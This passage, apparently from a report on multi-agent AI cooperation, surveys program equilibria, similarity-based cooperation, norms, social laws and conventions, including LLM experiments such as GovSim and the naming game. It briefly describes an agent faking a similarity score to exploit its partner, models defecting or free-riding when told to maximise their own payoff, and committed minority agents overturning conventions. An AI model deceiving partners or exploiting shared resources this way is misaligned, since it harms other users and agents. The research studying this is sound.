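Agents might also not need an enforcer if each could see how the others will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs, and each program reads the others' code before choosing an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

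Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, illustrate cooperation between programs that can read one another with CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and if one switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any outcome that the players can reach by acting independently and that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. But two CliqueBots written even slightly differently will defect against each other, although they follow the same rule.

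Another approach is for a program to cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Such proofs are difficult or impossible when the other program is a large neural network. Running the other program is easier than proving things about it, but two programs that always simulate each other will never finish. Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that choice.

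In the bandwidth game, a program that always sends at full rate gets 2 + 2ε jobs on average against this one, while a program that cooperates gets 3. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if ε is at most one half. Each decision takes an average of 1/ε program runs, counting the first. With ε = 5%, that is 20 runs, or 100,000 tokens per agent if each run takes 5,000 tokens. Raising ε to 40% reduces the average to 2.5 runs, but a program that always sends at full rate then gets 2.8 jobs instead of 2.1, only 0.2 fewer than if it cooperated.

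This method breaks down with three players. If a program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both other players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, as Cooper and colleagues point out. With a small ε, the simulations multiply and may never finish. For n players, the average is (n − 1)(1 − ε). Keeping it below one in a group of ten requires ε above about 89%, and a program that cooperates outright that often deters almost nobody from defecting. Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids the multiplication, but it doesn't always show whom to punish, because a player that defects in the simulation may only be punishing someone else.

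Cooper and colleagues restore cooperation by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence sets how many levels of simulation a program may run, and each simulated program gets a smaller limit, so the simulations must end. With this shared randomness, the programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player strictly more than it could guarantee itself. Without it, simulation cannot sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, but it still works in games where each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, such as the public goods game.

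Even with stopping, the method can require a lot of computation. If every program runs all its simulations afresh, one decision takes (n + 1)ᵀ program runs, or 1,331 for ten agents and three levels. But a simulated program's action depends only on the shared numbers and its level, so a common system could store each result and reuse it. The whole group would then need nT simulations, or 30 in this example. With a thousand agents and ε = 5%, the average would be 19,000 simulations, or 19 per agent. Without stored results, the expected number of runs is infinite for any small ε, because a few very long sequences dominate the average.

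All of this assumes that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Someone has to verify that, so reading code reduces the enforcer's job but doesn't eliminate it. Companies may also refuse to reveal their agents' prompts and models to competitors.

### Cooperating with an agent that thinks alike

Two agents might cooperate knowing only that they tend to make the same decisions. Suppose B will copy A's choice with probability s and otherwise send at full rate. If A holds back, it expects 3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s jobs. If A sends at full rate, it gets 2, so holding back is better when s is above one half.

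Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under *evidential decision theory*, because A's choice is evidence about what B will do. Proponents of *causal decision theory* reject it because A's choice doesn't affect B, and A gains by sending at full rate whatever B does.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar their decision-making was to the other player's, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions from each model at each level. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, less often above that, and never at 100%. One of its explanations was that two identical reasoners would both see that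 defecting was the dominant choice.

Similarity worked less well with three players. Of the five models tested in the public goods game, only Gemini 3 Flash cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%. Two others never cooperated more than 42% of the time.

The theory is more encouraging for this game, where an agent gains by switching to contributing if the probability b that each other agent would join the switch is above the threshold that δ has to reach under grim trigger. For r = 3, that threshold never exceeds one third. For symmetric games in general, though, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of agents n grows. Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium based on similarity b falls short of the best outcome in which everyone acts alike by at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs. With b = 99%, that limit is 1% for two agents, 9% for ten and 63% for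 a hundred.

A larger problem is that most models took little account of where the similarity score came from. Cooperation barely changed with the test used to produce the score, and Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt said that it came from coin tosses or dice. The models also overrated their similarity to others. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from answers to very hard exam questions, the models almost always defected, and their average score on the *CoopEval* scale was 0.02. When the models judged their own similarity from the other's answers and reasoning on the same questions, the average rose to 0.62.

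In the prisoner's dilemma, mediation scored 0.83 and contracts 0.84, higher than every version of similarity that Kundu and colleagues tested. Their best calculated scores were about 0.72, below even repetition at 0.77, and their best self-judged version scored 0.80. They rank the calculated scores just above mediation and the self-judged version level with contracts, but that ranking compares their results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with averages over four dilemmas. The models also differed between the two studies, so any ranking is rough.

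An agent that can fake its similarity score can profit by persuading a partner on the network link that they are 95% similar and then sending at full rate. It finishes 4 jobs, while the partner finishes 1.

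## Shared norms

A *norm* is a rule of conduct that agents in a group expect one another to follow. Agents that break it face disapproval or sanctions. Unlike a contract, which binds only the agents that sign it, a norm applies to everyone in the group, including agents that join later.

A norm has three parts: a rule, an expectation and a response when someone breaks the rule. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) distinguish two kinds of expectation. An *empirical expectation* is a belief about what others typically do, and a *normative expectation* is a belief about what one ought to do. An agent may think that everyone should follow a rule and still expect most agents to break it.

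Suppose a thousand agents share a queue for computing time, under the rule that no agent starts a second long job while others are waiting to start their first. Each agent would gain by ignoring the rule. What kind of rule it is depends on what keeps agents to it:

- It is a **law** if the operator imposes it and penalises breaches, whatever the agents think of it.
- It is a **contract** if the agents have signed an agreement to pay one another a set amount for each breach.
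- It is a **norm** if agents follow it because they expect the others to, and respond to a breach themselves, for example by refusing to swap slots with the offender.

A *convention* solves a different problem, such as whether to label pressing jobs "urgent" or "P1". Once the other agents all use one label, an agent gains nothing by using a different one, so nobody has to enforce the choice.

### What a norm saves and what it still costs

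A norm gives an agent with a long job one rule to consult. Otherwise, the agent might have to agree on priorities with each of the 999 others, and do so again whenever the jobs in the queue change. But the group still has to teach the rule to newcomers, interpret it in unclear cases, punish breaches and revise it if it works badly.

The table gives an example in tokens, assuming that each agent submits 20 jobs a day and that new agents replace a tenth of the existing ones each day.

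| Cost | Assumption | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching newcomers, per day | 200 tokens to read the rule | 200 | 20,000 | n |
| Unclear cases, per day | 1% of jobs, 2,000 tokens each | 4,000 | 400,000 | n |
| Sanctions, per day | 0.5% of jobs, 2,000 tokens each | 2,000 | 200,000 | n |
| One revision by open discussion | Everyone reads a 100-token comment from everyone else | 9,000 | 99.9 million | n² |

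The daily overhead is 620 tokens per agent in both groups, but a revision takes 900 tokens per agent in the group of ten and 99,900 in the group of a thousand. If a bad rule wastes 1,000 tokens per agent per day, the small group takes less than a day to recover the tokens used to replace it, while the large group takes about 100 days. Large groups therefore have more reason to keep bad rules.

Voting can replace open discussion. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a procedure in which each agent calls its language model twice per round, once to propose a norm and once to vote. The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the total amount of reading still grows quadratically if every agent reads every proposal, as with contracts.

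The wording of a rule affects how many cases are unclear. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), older multi-agent systems used explicit rules that a machine could check, while language-model agents rely more on implicit norms in ordinary language. A program can enforce "no second job longer than 60 minutes", but an agent can evade that rule by splitting a long job into ten short ones. "Don't hog the queue" covers this trick, but somebody has to decide what counts as hogging.

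Newcomers also take longer to teach if nobody has written the rule down. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents that reasoned explicitly about possible rules quickly learned a group's norms by watching experienced members, and maintained those norms without sanctions as the membership changed. Language models seem to be worse at this. *Reading the Room* (2026) reports that they needed an explicit framework for reasoning about norms before they could acquire a community's norm, and that they copied unnecessary behaviour even when penalised for it. *NormGym* (2026) provides a stricter test, in which a newcomer must infer a norm from other agents' conduct and from public sanctions. The norm is deliberately arbitrary, so the newcomer can't rely on customs it learned in training.

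### Designing rules in advance

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied how designers could choose rules before the agents start work. One of their examples was a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, programmed by different members of the department. No single programmer could control all the robots, and if the robots negotiated whenever their paths crossed, they might have to negotiate at every step. If every robot keeps to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a rule a *social law*. They assume that every agent obeys it, so they include no enforcement.

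They calculated how efficient several such laws would be on an L-by-L grid where robots receive destinations at random times. Under the simplest law, every robot follows the same snaking route through every square. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but a robot going to a neighbouring square may have to travel almost the whole route, which is about 10,000 steps when L is 100.

A more flexible law sets up one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first. Robots must be able to sense others one square away. When there are few robots compared with L, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2L steps. With L = 100, a 100-step trip takes about 300 steps. If ten robots simply took turns to move, the same trip would take about 1,000 steps, and each added robot would lengthen the delay.

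When the number of robots grows in proportion to L, Shoham and Tennenholtz need a stricter law. Each robot still reaches a destination within 4L steps without exchanging messages, but it has less choice of route, and a robot with several destinations may need extra laps.

Finding a good law is hard because a prohibition can help and hinder the same agent. A ban on left turns makes other robots more predictable, but it removes a move that each robot may need. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law *useful* if every agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the others lawfully do. They proved that finding a useful law is *NP-complete*. Roughly, this means that a proposed law is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Thirty possible prohibitions can be combined into 2³⁰, or about a billion, candidate laws.

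The proof describes an agent that must get through a chain of steps, with up to three possible actions at each. An action works only if the law forbids its opposite, and the same actions and opposites appear at many steps. A prohibition that lets the agent through one step may therefore block it at another, so the designer can't deal with the steps one at a time.

In this result, the difficulty of designing rules grows with the number of states an agent can be in, not with the number of agents. More versatile agents may therefore make rules harder to design even if the group stays the same size. However, the designer has to solve the problem only once. Shoham and Tennenholtz also show that the search becomes manageable if an agent's state divides into a few components, such as a robot's position, direction and arm, and only a few rules affect each one.

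A group may have several useful laws to choose from. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) favour one that restricts agents as little as possible, because it leaves them the most room to adapt when their abilities or goals change. This could also delay the need to revise the law.

Obedience is a bigger problem. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that some laws may be irrational to obey when each agent has a different designer. The rule for the compute queue is one such law, since an agent gains by taking a second slot.

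### Getting agents to enforce a norm

Agents have to punish breaches for such a norm to last, but each would rather leave the punishing to others. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed solving this with a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish a breach. He simulated players who varied in boldness, which was how readily they broke a rule, and vengefulness, which was how readily they punished breaches they saw. Players with higher scores had more successors. Because punishing lowered the punisher's own score, vengefulness tended to decline, and then rule-breaking returned. When players also punished those who let a breach pass, the norm could last if the group was vengeful enough at the start.

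A metanorm works only if somebody punishes the non-punishers, which could raise the original problem again. Axelrod's model avoids this by having a single trait determine how readily a player punishes both rule-breakers and those who let them off. A developer could build this link into its own agents, but another developer's agents might not have it. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes an experiment in which language-model agents with different levels of boldness and vengefulness formed norms and metanorms through conversation.

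Metanorms require many observations in large groups. After one breach among ten agents, nine could punish it, and eight others watch each of those nine to see whether it does, which makes 72 observations. Among a thousand agents, one breach leads to 997,002. If the number of breaches also grows in proportion to the size of the group, the total grows with the cube of that size. A public log of who responded would reduce the work to one check per potential punisher, or 999 per breach in the group of a thousand.

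Agents can also learn to enforce norms through *reinforcement learning*, in which they try actions and repeat those that bring reward. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), agents foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acted only after a delay, so agents had trouble learning which berries made them ill. They did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo, because other agents punished them immediately.

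Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The agents learned to punish breaches and obey both taboos faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning, probably because the useless rule gave them more breaches to practise on. But they also had to give up harmless food, so a useless rule makes most sense while agents are still learning to enforce the useful ones. The team expanded the work into a longer article in 2022.

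In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn independently, except that each could see every sanction in the group. Part of each agent learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and the researchers gave the agents a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punished. Norms emerged without anyone specifying them. Because that motive was built in, however, the result doesn't show that agents interested only in their own rewards would punish others.

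Publishing every sanction also gives agents more to read. In the compute queue, a thousand agents receive 100 sanctions a day in total. If every agent reads a 50-token notice of each sanction, together they read 5 million tokens a day, 25 times as many as the sanctions themselves use.

Agents that punish whatever the group punishes can also preserve a bad rule. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes this effect in human societies, where the sanctions that sustain cooperation also enforce food taboos, clothing customs and sometimes harmful practices.

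### Language-model agents on a shared lake

The GovSim benchmark was an early test of whether language-model agents could develop norms for a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) placed five agents around a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately chose their catches, learned what everyone had caught and then talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons were left, the fishery collapsed.

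The agents could each catch 10 tons a month forever. If each took 12, the lake would fall to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents would empty it in the third. One agent taking 20 tons while the others took 10 each would have the same effect.

Piatti and colleagues also used two mathematically equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river, and ran each model five times in each. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the models never did, and several ruined the resource in the first month. Overuse rose by 22% when the better models were not allowed to talk.

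They also tried *universalisation*, a form of moral reasoning based on the question "What if everybody did that?" They told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and the agents collected 29 more units.

The added sentence prompted moral reasoning, but it also told agents the largest amount they could safely take. Many of the models couldn't reliably work out that amount themselves, so the improvement may have come from the number instead of the question. *Theory of Scene* (2026) treats the sentence as a hint and removes it from its own version of GovSim. A cleaner test would ask the question without giving the number.

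### Newer models that write their own rules

Newer models did reasonably well in a version of the fishery that let them make binding rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents again shared a lake for twelve rounds, but each now needed 7 units per round, and an agent that ran out of savings was permanently eliminated. Agents could write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them, and the system carried out the laws that passed.

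When fish were plentiful, the community lasted all twelve rounds with no one starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. The scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 scores, because the original agents could not starve.

The laws barely helped when the lake could no longer feed everyone. In the harshest setting, it eventually yielded 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. No community without laws avoided starvation, and only one in forty with laws did. The agents often proposed expelling a member by majority vote, a form of suppression, but rarely agreed to it. Across all three levels of scarcity, 16.9% of proposals would have removed an agent named on the ballot, and only 1.6% of those passed.

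Rehm then had models vote repeatedly on one law. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent that the law would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the program's full code did not eliminate the difference. Agents may approve a rule more easily when they cannot yet see whom it will harm, even if they can read its code.

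A reserve of 100 units let some communities avoid this choice. It could cover the final shortfall of 7 units per round for the whole game, although the agents still had to pass a law to distribute it. The share of communities that survived without starvation rose to 27.5%, and almost all of these kept all five members.

### Larger groups and selfish instructions

Five agents are too few to show how well norms hold in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to 256. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies as programs, under instructions to be either collective or selfish. The agents could not communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't single out an offender.

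Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. In the table, 0% is the group's lowest possible total payoff and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster that needs half the group to contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

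In groups of 64, selfish instructions became dominant in all three games. If half the users choose collective instructions, one in sixteen random groups of four contains only collective agents, and its success can attract imitators, but a random group of 64 almost never contains only collective agents. The public goods game also became a harsher dilemma as the group grew, because the multiplier stayed at 2. The result applies to groups without communication, reputation or sanctions, not to large groups in general.

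The instructions strongly affected the strategies. In the public goods game, Claude's strategies cooperated in 68% of the situations tested under collective instructions and 8% under selfish ones. GPT's rate fell from 67% to 9%, and Gemini's from 39% to 14%. In play, though, groups made up entirely of selfish Gemini strategies still did well in this game, because those strategies kept cooperating until near the end.

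One selfish agent can also damage an established norm. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage a resource for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the resource lasted fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

These experiments don't show whether a norm learned in training would survive an instruction to maximise payoff. To test that, researchers would have to train a norm into one copy of a model but not another, and give both the same selfish instruction. Willis and colleagues suggest studying training that favours the group as a next step. For now, the evidence suggests that any cooperative habits these models acquired in ordinary training are weak protection against defection. *CoopEval* found that nearly all its models defected when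 told to maximise their own points and given no mechanism to support cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models often free-ride in public goods games. A norm backed by sanctions depends less on agents' willingness to cooperate.

### When groups with different norms meet

Suppose agents from two companies share the compute queue. One company's agents serve jobs in order of arrival, and the other's serve the shortest job first. When a short job overtakes a long one, the first group sees a breach of a norm that the second group doesn't hold. If both groups punish breaches, each punishes the other's agents for following their own norm. Metanorms make this worse, because a group may also punish its own agents for tolerating the outsiders.

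When two groups follow different norms, their relative size affects which has more reason to switch. If 900 agents follow one norm and 100 the other, an agent in the minority meets the unfamiliar norm in about 90% of its dealings, while an agent in the majority meets it in about 10%. With 500 agents in each group, both meet it about half the time, so neither group has more reason to switch.

Muralidharan and colleagues tested a mild version of such a clash. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four, and each agent could contribute up to 10 units per round. Partway through, the researchers replaced four agents with new ones whose norm was to contribute half of what the community expected. When they made the replacement after 20 rounds, the difference between newcomers and the rest almost disappeared within five rounds. When they made it after only 10, some of the difference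 remained. Discussion helped the group recover more than partner choice did.

The established norm had an advantage in the test because two thirds of the agents already followed it. The agents could also compromise on a contribution between the two norms. Compromise is harder when one rule puts the oldest job first and the other puts the shortest job first. All the models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

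The outcome can also depend on how easily agents can judge one another. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated populations of language-model agents with different moral outlooks. Agents that cooperated only with cooperators did best when they could see others' moral types and had many chances to interact. When judging others took a lot of effort, agents that cooperated with everyone did best, partly because nobody could misread their behaviour.

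Groups can avoid some clashes by agreeing in advance whose norm applies. For example, if visiting agents always followed the norm of whoever owns the queue, companies would not need to negotiate pair by pair, but each agent would have to learn the local norm wherever it works.

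## Conventions that form without a designer

A group can settle on a convention without a designer, a vote or a leader when its members don't mind which option wins as long as everyone uses it. For example, two companies whose agents share a queue don't mind whether the agents label pressing jobs "urgent" or "P1". They may disagree about which job should go first, so that is harder to settle.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard definition of a convention in 1969. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a *convention* if

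- everyone follows it,
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it, and
- everyone prefers to follow it provided the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem.

There must also be an alternative that everyone would have preferred to follow if the others had, such as "urgent" instead of "P1". These facts must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Lewis allowed for a few exceptions to each condition. Experiments on AI agents usually measure only whether agents follow the same regularity, because it is easier to count the labels agents use than to measure their expectations.

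### The naming game

The *naming game* is the standard model of how a convention can form through meetings between pairs of agents. Each agent keeps a list of names for the same thing, and every list starts empty. Each interaction pairs two agents at random, one as speaker and the other as listener.

1. The speaker picks a name at random from its list. If its list is empty, it invents a name.
2. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete every other name from their lists.
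3. If the listener doesn't have it, the listener adds it.

Suppose the speaker's list is "urgent" and "P1", and the listener's is "P1" and "hot". If the speaker picks "P1", both agents keep only "P1". If it picks "urgent", the listener ends up with three names. Neither agent knows what the rest of the group is doing.

*A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (2017) divides the process into three phases. Agents first invent names, then the names spread and the agents' lists of names grow, and finally one name replaces the rest. When any agent can meet any other, consensus among n agents takes on the order of n^1.5 interactions, or n^0.5 per agent. Going from ten agents to a thousand multiplies the total by 1,000 and each agent's share by 10. If each pair instead needed its own agreement, the number of agreements would grow by a factor of 11,100.

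A rough calculation explains the exponent. An agent invents a name only if it speaks before it has heard one, so about n/2 names circulate at first. If each agent knows k of them, the listener knows the name the speaker uses with a probability of about 2k/n. When the listener knows it, the two agents delete about 2k names from their lists. Otherwise, the listener adds one. Gains and losses balance when (2k/n) × 2k = 1, so k is about √n/2, or 16 names per agent in a group of a thousand. The group then holds about n^1.5/2 names. Since each interaction adds only one or two, reaching that point takes on the order of n^1.5 interactions.

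The final switch to one name is abrupt, especially in large groups. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006) found that the duration of the switch grows only as n^1.25. In a group 16 times larger, the switch takes up half as large a share of the whole process. An operator watching a large group might therefore see little sign of agreement until shortly before the group reaches it.

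### Language models in the naming game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced the fixed rules with language models. In their main experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Both agents in a pair simultaneously chose a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the choices and results of its last five interactions. Its instructions did not mention a wider population or offer any reward for agreement across it.

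Agents rarely chose the same letter at first, but then most came to use one letter. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B each had a shared letter by round 15, while the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, in about the same number of rounds, and so did groups choosing from 26 letters.

In later work, the same research group defines a round as having as many interactions as there are agents. If that definition applies here, each agent takes part in about two interactions per round, so fifteen rounds come to about 30 interactions per agent, whether the group has 24 agents or 200. The naming game's growth with √n comes from the large stock of names that agents invent. Agents choosing from a short list skip most of this invention phase, so a designer who supplies ten acceptable labels can save a large group much of the effort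 without deciding which label it adopts.

### A preference that no single agent has

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, although all ten were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. One cause is agents' existing preferences. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on "A", because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it from the start.

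Ashery and colleagues found a second cause in a test with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third interaction, agents chose M 56.3% of the time, and populations went on to favour it.

The preference came from how agents interpreted mixed experience. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Once M was slightly more common, agents succeeded with it more often, and after a success they nearly always repeated their choice. A developer who tested one agent at a time, with an empty memory, would find no preference.

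### How few agents can overturn a convention

A minority can overturn an established convention if its members always use an alternative. Ashery and colleagues started populations with every agent's memory full of successful uses of one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The whole population switched when there were enough of these committed agents, and otherwise stayed mixed.

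The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. In one Llama 3 70B population, one agent out of 48 (2%) was enough, while a Llama 2 70B population required a majority of 67%. A letter that populations tended to choose anyway was harder to overturn, and Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the less favored letter without any committed agents. In theoretical models, the threshold is between 10% and 40%, and in a similar experiment with people it was about 25%.

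These thresholds depend partly on how long the researchers waited. For three of the four models, they counted a switch only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed eventually. The result is still a warning for open markets. The committed agents here lose only the points from failed matches, which an attacker may not care about, whereas a norm backed by sanctions would penalize them for each breach.

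### Following the majority

Agents can also settle on an option by looking at what everyone else has chosen. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026) measured how strongly language models follow a majority when neither of two options is better. Their study, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, appeared in *Science Advances*. The 2025 preprint, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, describes the procedure.

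1. Half the agents start with one opinion and half with the other. The opinions are the letters k and z.
2. The program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with their current opinions.
3. The agent replies with the opinion it wants to support, and that becomes its new opinion.
4. The program repeats this until everyone agrees or each agent has had ten updates on average.

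Agents have no memory, earn nothing for agreeing and receive no instruction to agree. The program swaps the two letters at random, so a preference for one letter cannot decide the outcome. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached it in none. Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but didn't reach it in time.

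Let m be the lead of the first opinion, meaning the number of agents that hold it minus the number that hold the other, divided by n. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. Agents choose at random when β is zero and join the majority more reliably as β increases. With 30 agents against 20, m is 0.2, and an agent joins the larger side 60% of the time if β is 1 and 77% of the time if β is 3. The same formula describes how atoms in a simple magnet line up with one another. The formula fitted every model tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority.

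The first of two important values of β is 1. After agents update, the expected lead is tanh(βm), which is close to βm when m is small. If β is below 1, any lead shrinks and the group stays divided. If β is above 1, a small lead grows, but it may stop growing before all agents agree. With β at 1.5, about 93% of a large group ends up on one side, and the agents in the remaining 7% keep changing.

Full agreement requires β to reach about (ln n)/2. When all n agents already agree, each one switches to the other opinion with probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is n × e^(−2β). This falls below one when β exceeds (ln n)/2, which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. The time to agree grows logarithmically with n above this threshold but exponentially below it, where a large group will in practice never agree completely.

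For most models, β fell and the threshold rose as the group grew. The *critical group size* is the size at which the two are equal. The preprint puts it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The published abstract puts the critical size for advanced models above 1,000. AlphaGalileo's press release on the published study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, gives a range from about 30 for simpler models to about 1,000 for the strongest.

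These models all date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of the limits of current ones, especially because the critical size rose with the models' general ability. The results for the largest groups also come from few runs. The average time to agree for GPT-4 Turbo is based on three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000.

A group above its critical size may still agree well enough for most purposes. With β at 2.5, a thousand agents fall short of the threshold, but only about seven of them dissent at any moment. That would matter for a vote that must be unanimous, but hardly for a job label. In one of the preprint's simulations, any group that failed to agree split in two along the lines of opinion, though real agents need not split over a few dissenters. Under this rule, a group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents kept splitting until only small, stable groups remained.

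None of these groups formed a convention by Lewis's definition, because their members gained nothing by matching. De Marzo, quoted in Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". He expects that rewards would make agreement easier. These groups already had an easier choice than the small models tested by Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, which had several numbers to choose from and often ran out of time.

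### What it costs to read everyone's opinion

An agent that follows the majority reads n − 1 opinions before each update. With ten updates per agent, the group reads 10n(n − 1) opinions in total. The table assumes five tokens per opinion.

| Agents (n) | Readings per agent | Readings in total | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 490 | 24,500 | 122,500 |
| 200 | 1,990 | 398,000 | 2 million |
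| 1,000 | 9,990 | about 10 million | about 50 million |

These totals are upper limits, since a run stops as soon as everyone agrees. They grow with the square of n, just as the totals do when every agent reads every other agent's proposal for a contract.

Agents in the naming game read much less, because each one sees only its own last five interactions. With about 30 interactions per agent, a group of 200 reads at most 30,000 records, compared with 398,000 opinions. The work per agent doesn't grow with the size of the group as long as the number of rounds stays the same.

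A public tally could also replace the list. If each agent saw only "510 for k, 490 for z", a thousand agents updating ten times each would read 10,000 tallies in total. Someone would have to keep the count honestly, though, and agents might respond differently to a total than to a list of names. A trusted agent that can reach all the others can announce the label, so conventions that form on their own are most useful where no such agent exists.

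### Larger groups make the winner predictable

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, large groups had trouble agreeing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) that large groups playing the naming game nearly always agree, and nearly always on the same word.

Flint and colleagues studied two-word games with groups far too large to run with live models. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can be in only 1,365 memory states, so they gave each model a prompt for each state, recorded the probability of each word and simulated the agents from these probabilities. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results. The study used Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his".

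The table gives the results for GPT-4o with the words "African" and "White". A single agent had no preference between them.

| Agents (n) | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group luck averages out and a slight bias in how agents react to experience decides it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

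Group size can reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of all four models behaved almost alike when choosing between "her" and "his", but Phi and Qwen populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". Large Llama populations did not settle on either word for two of the eleven pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

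A trial with ten agents can therefore mislead a company that plans to run a thousand. If one word wins in 72% of trials, the company might conclude that the choice is largely a matter of chance, when at full scale that word would always win. This predictability could also help the company, since it can simulate the large group with 1,365 prompts per pair of words. The simulation works only if the real agents all use the model and kind of memory that were tested.

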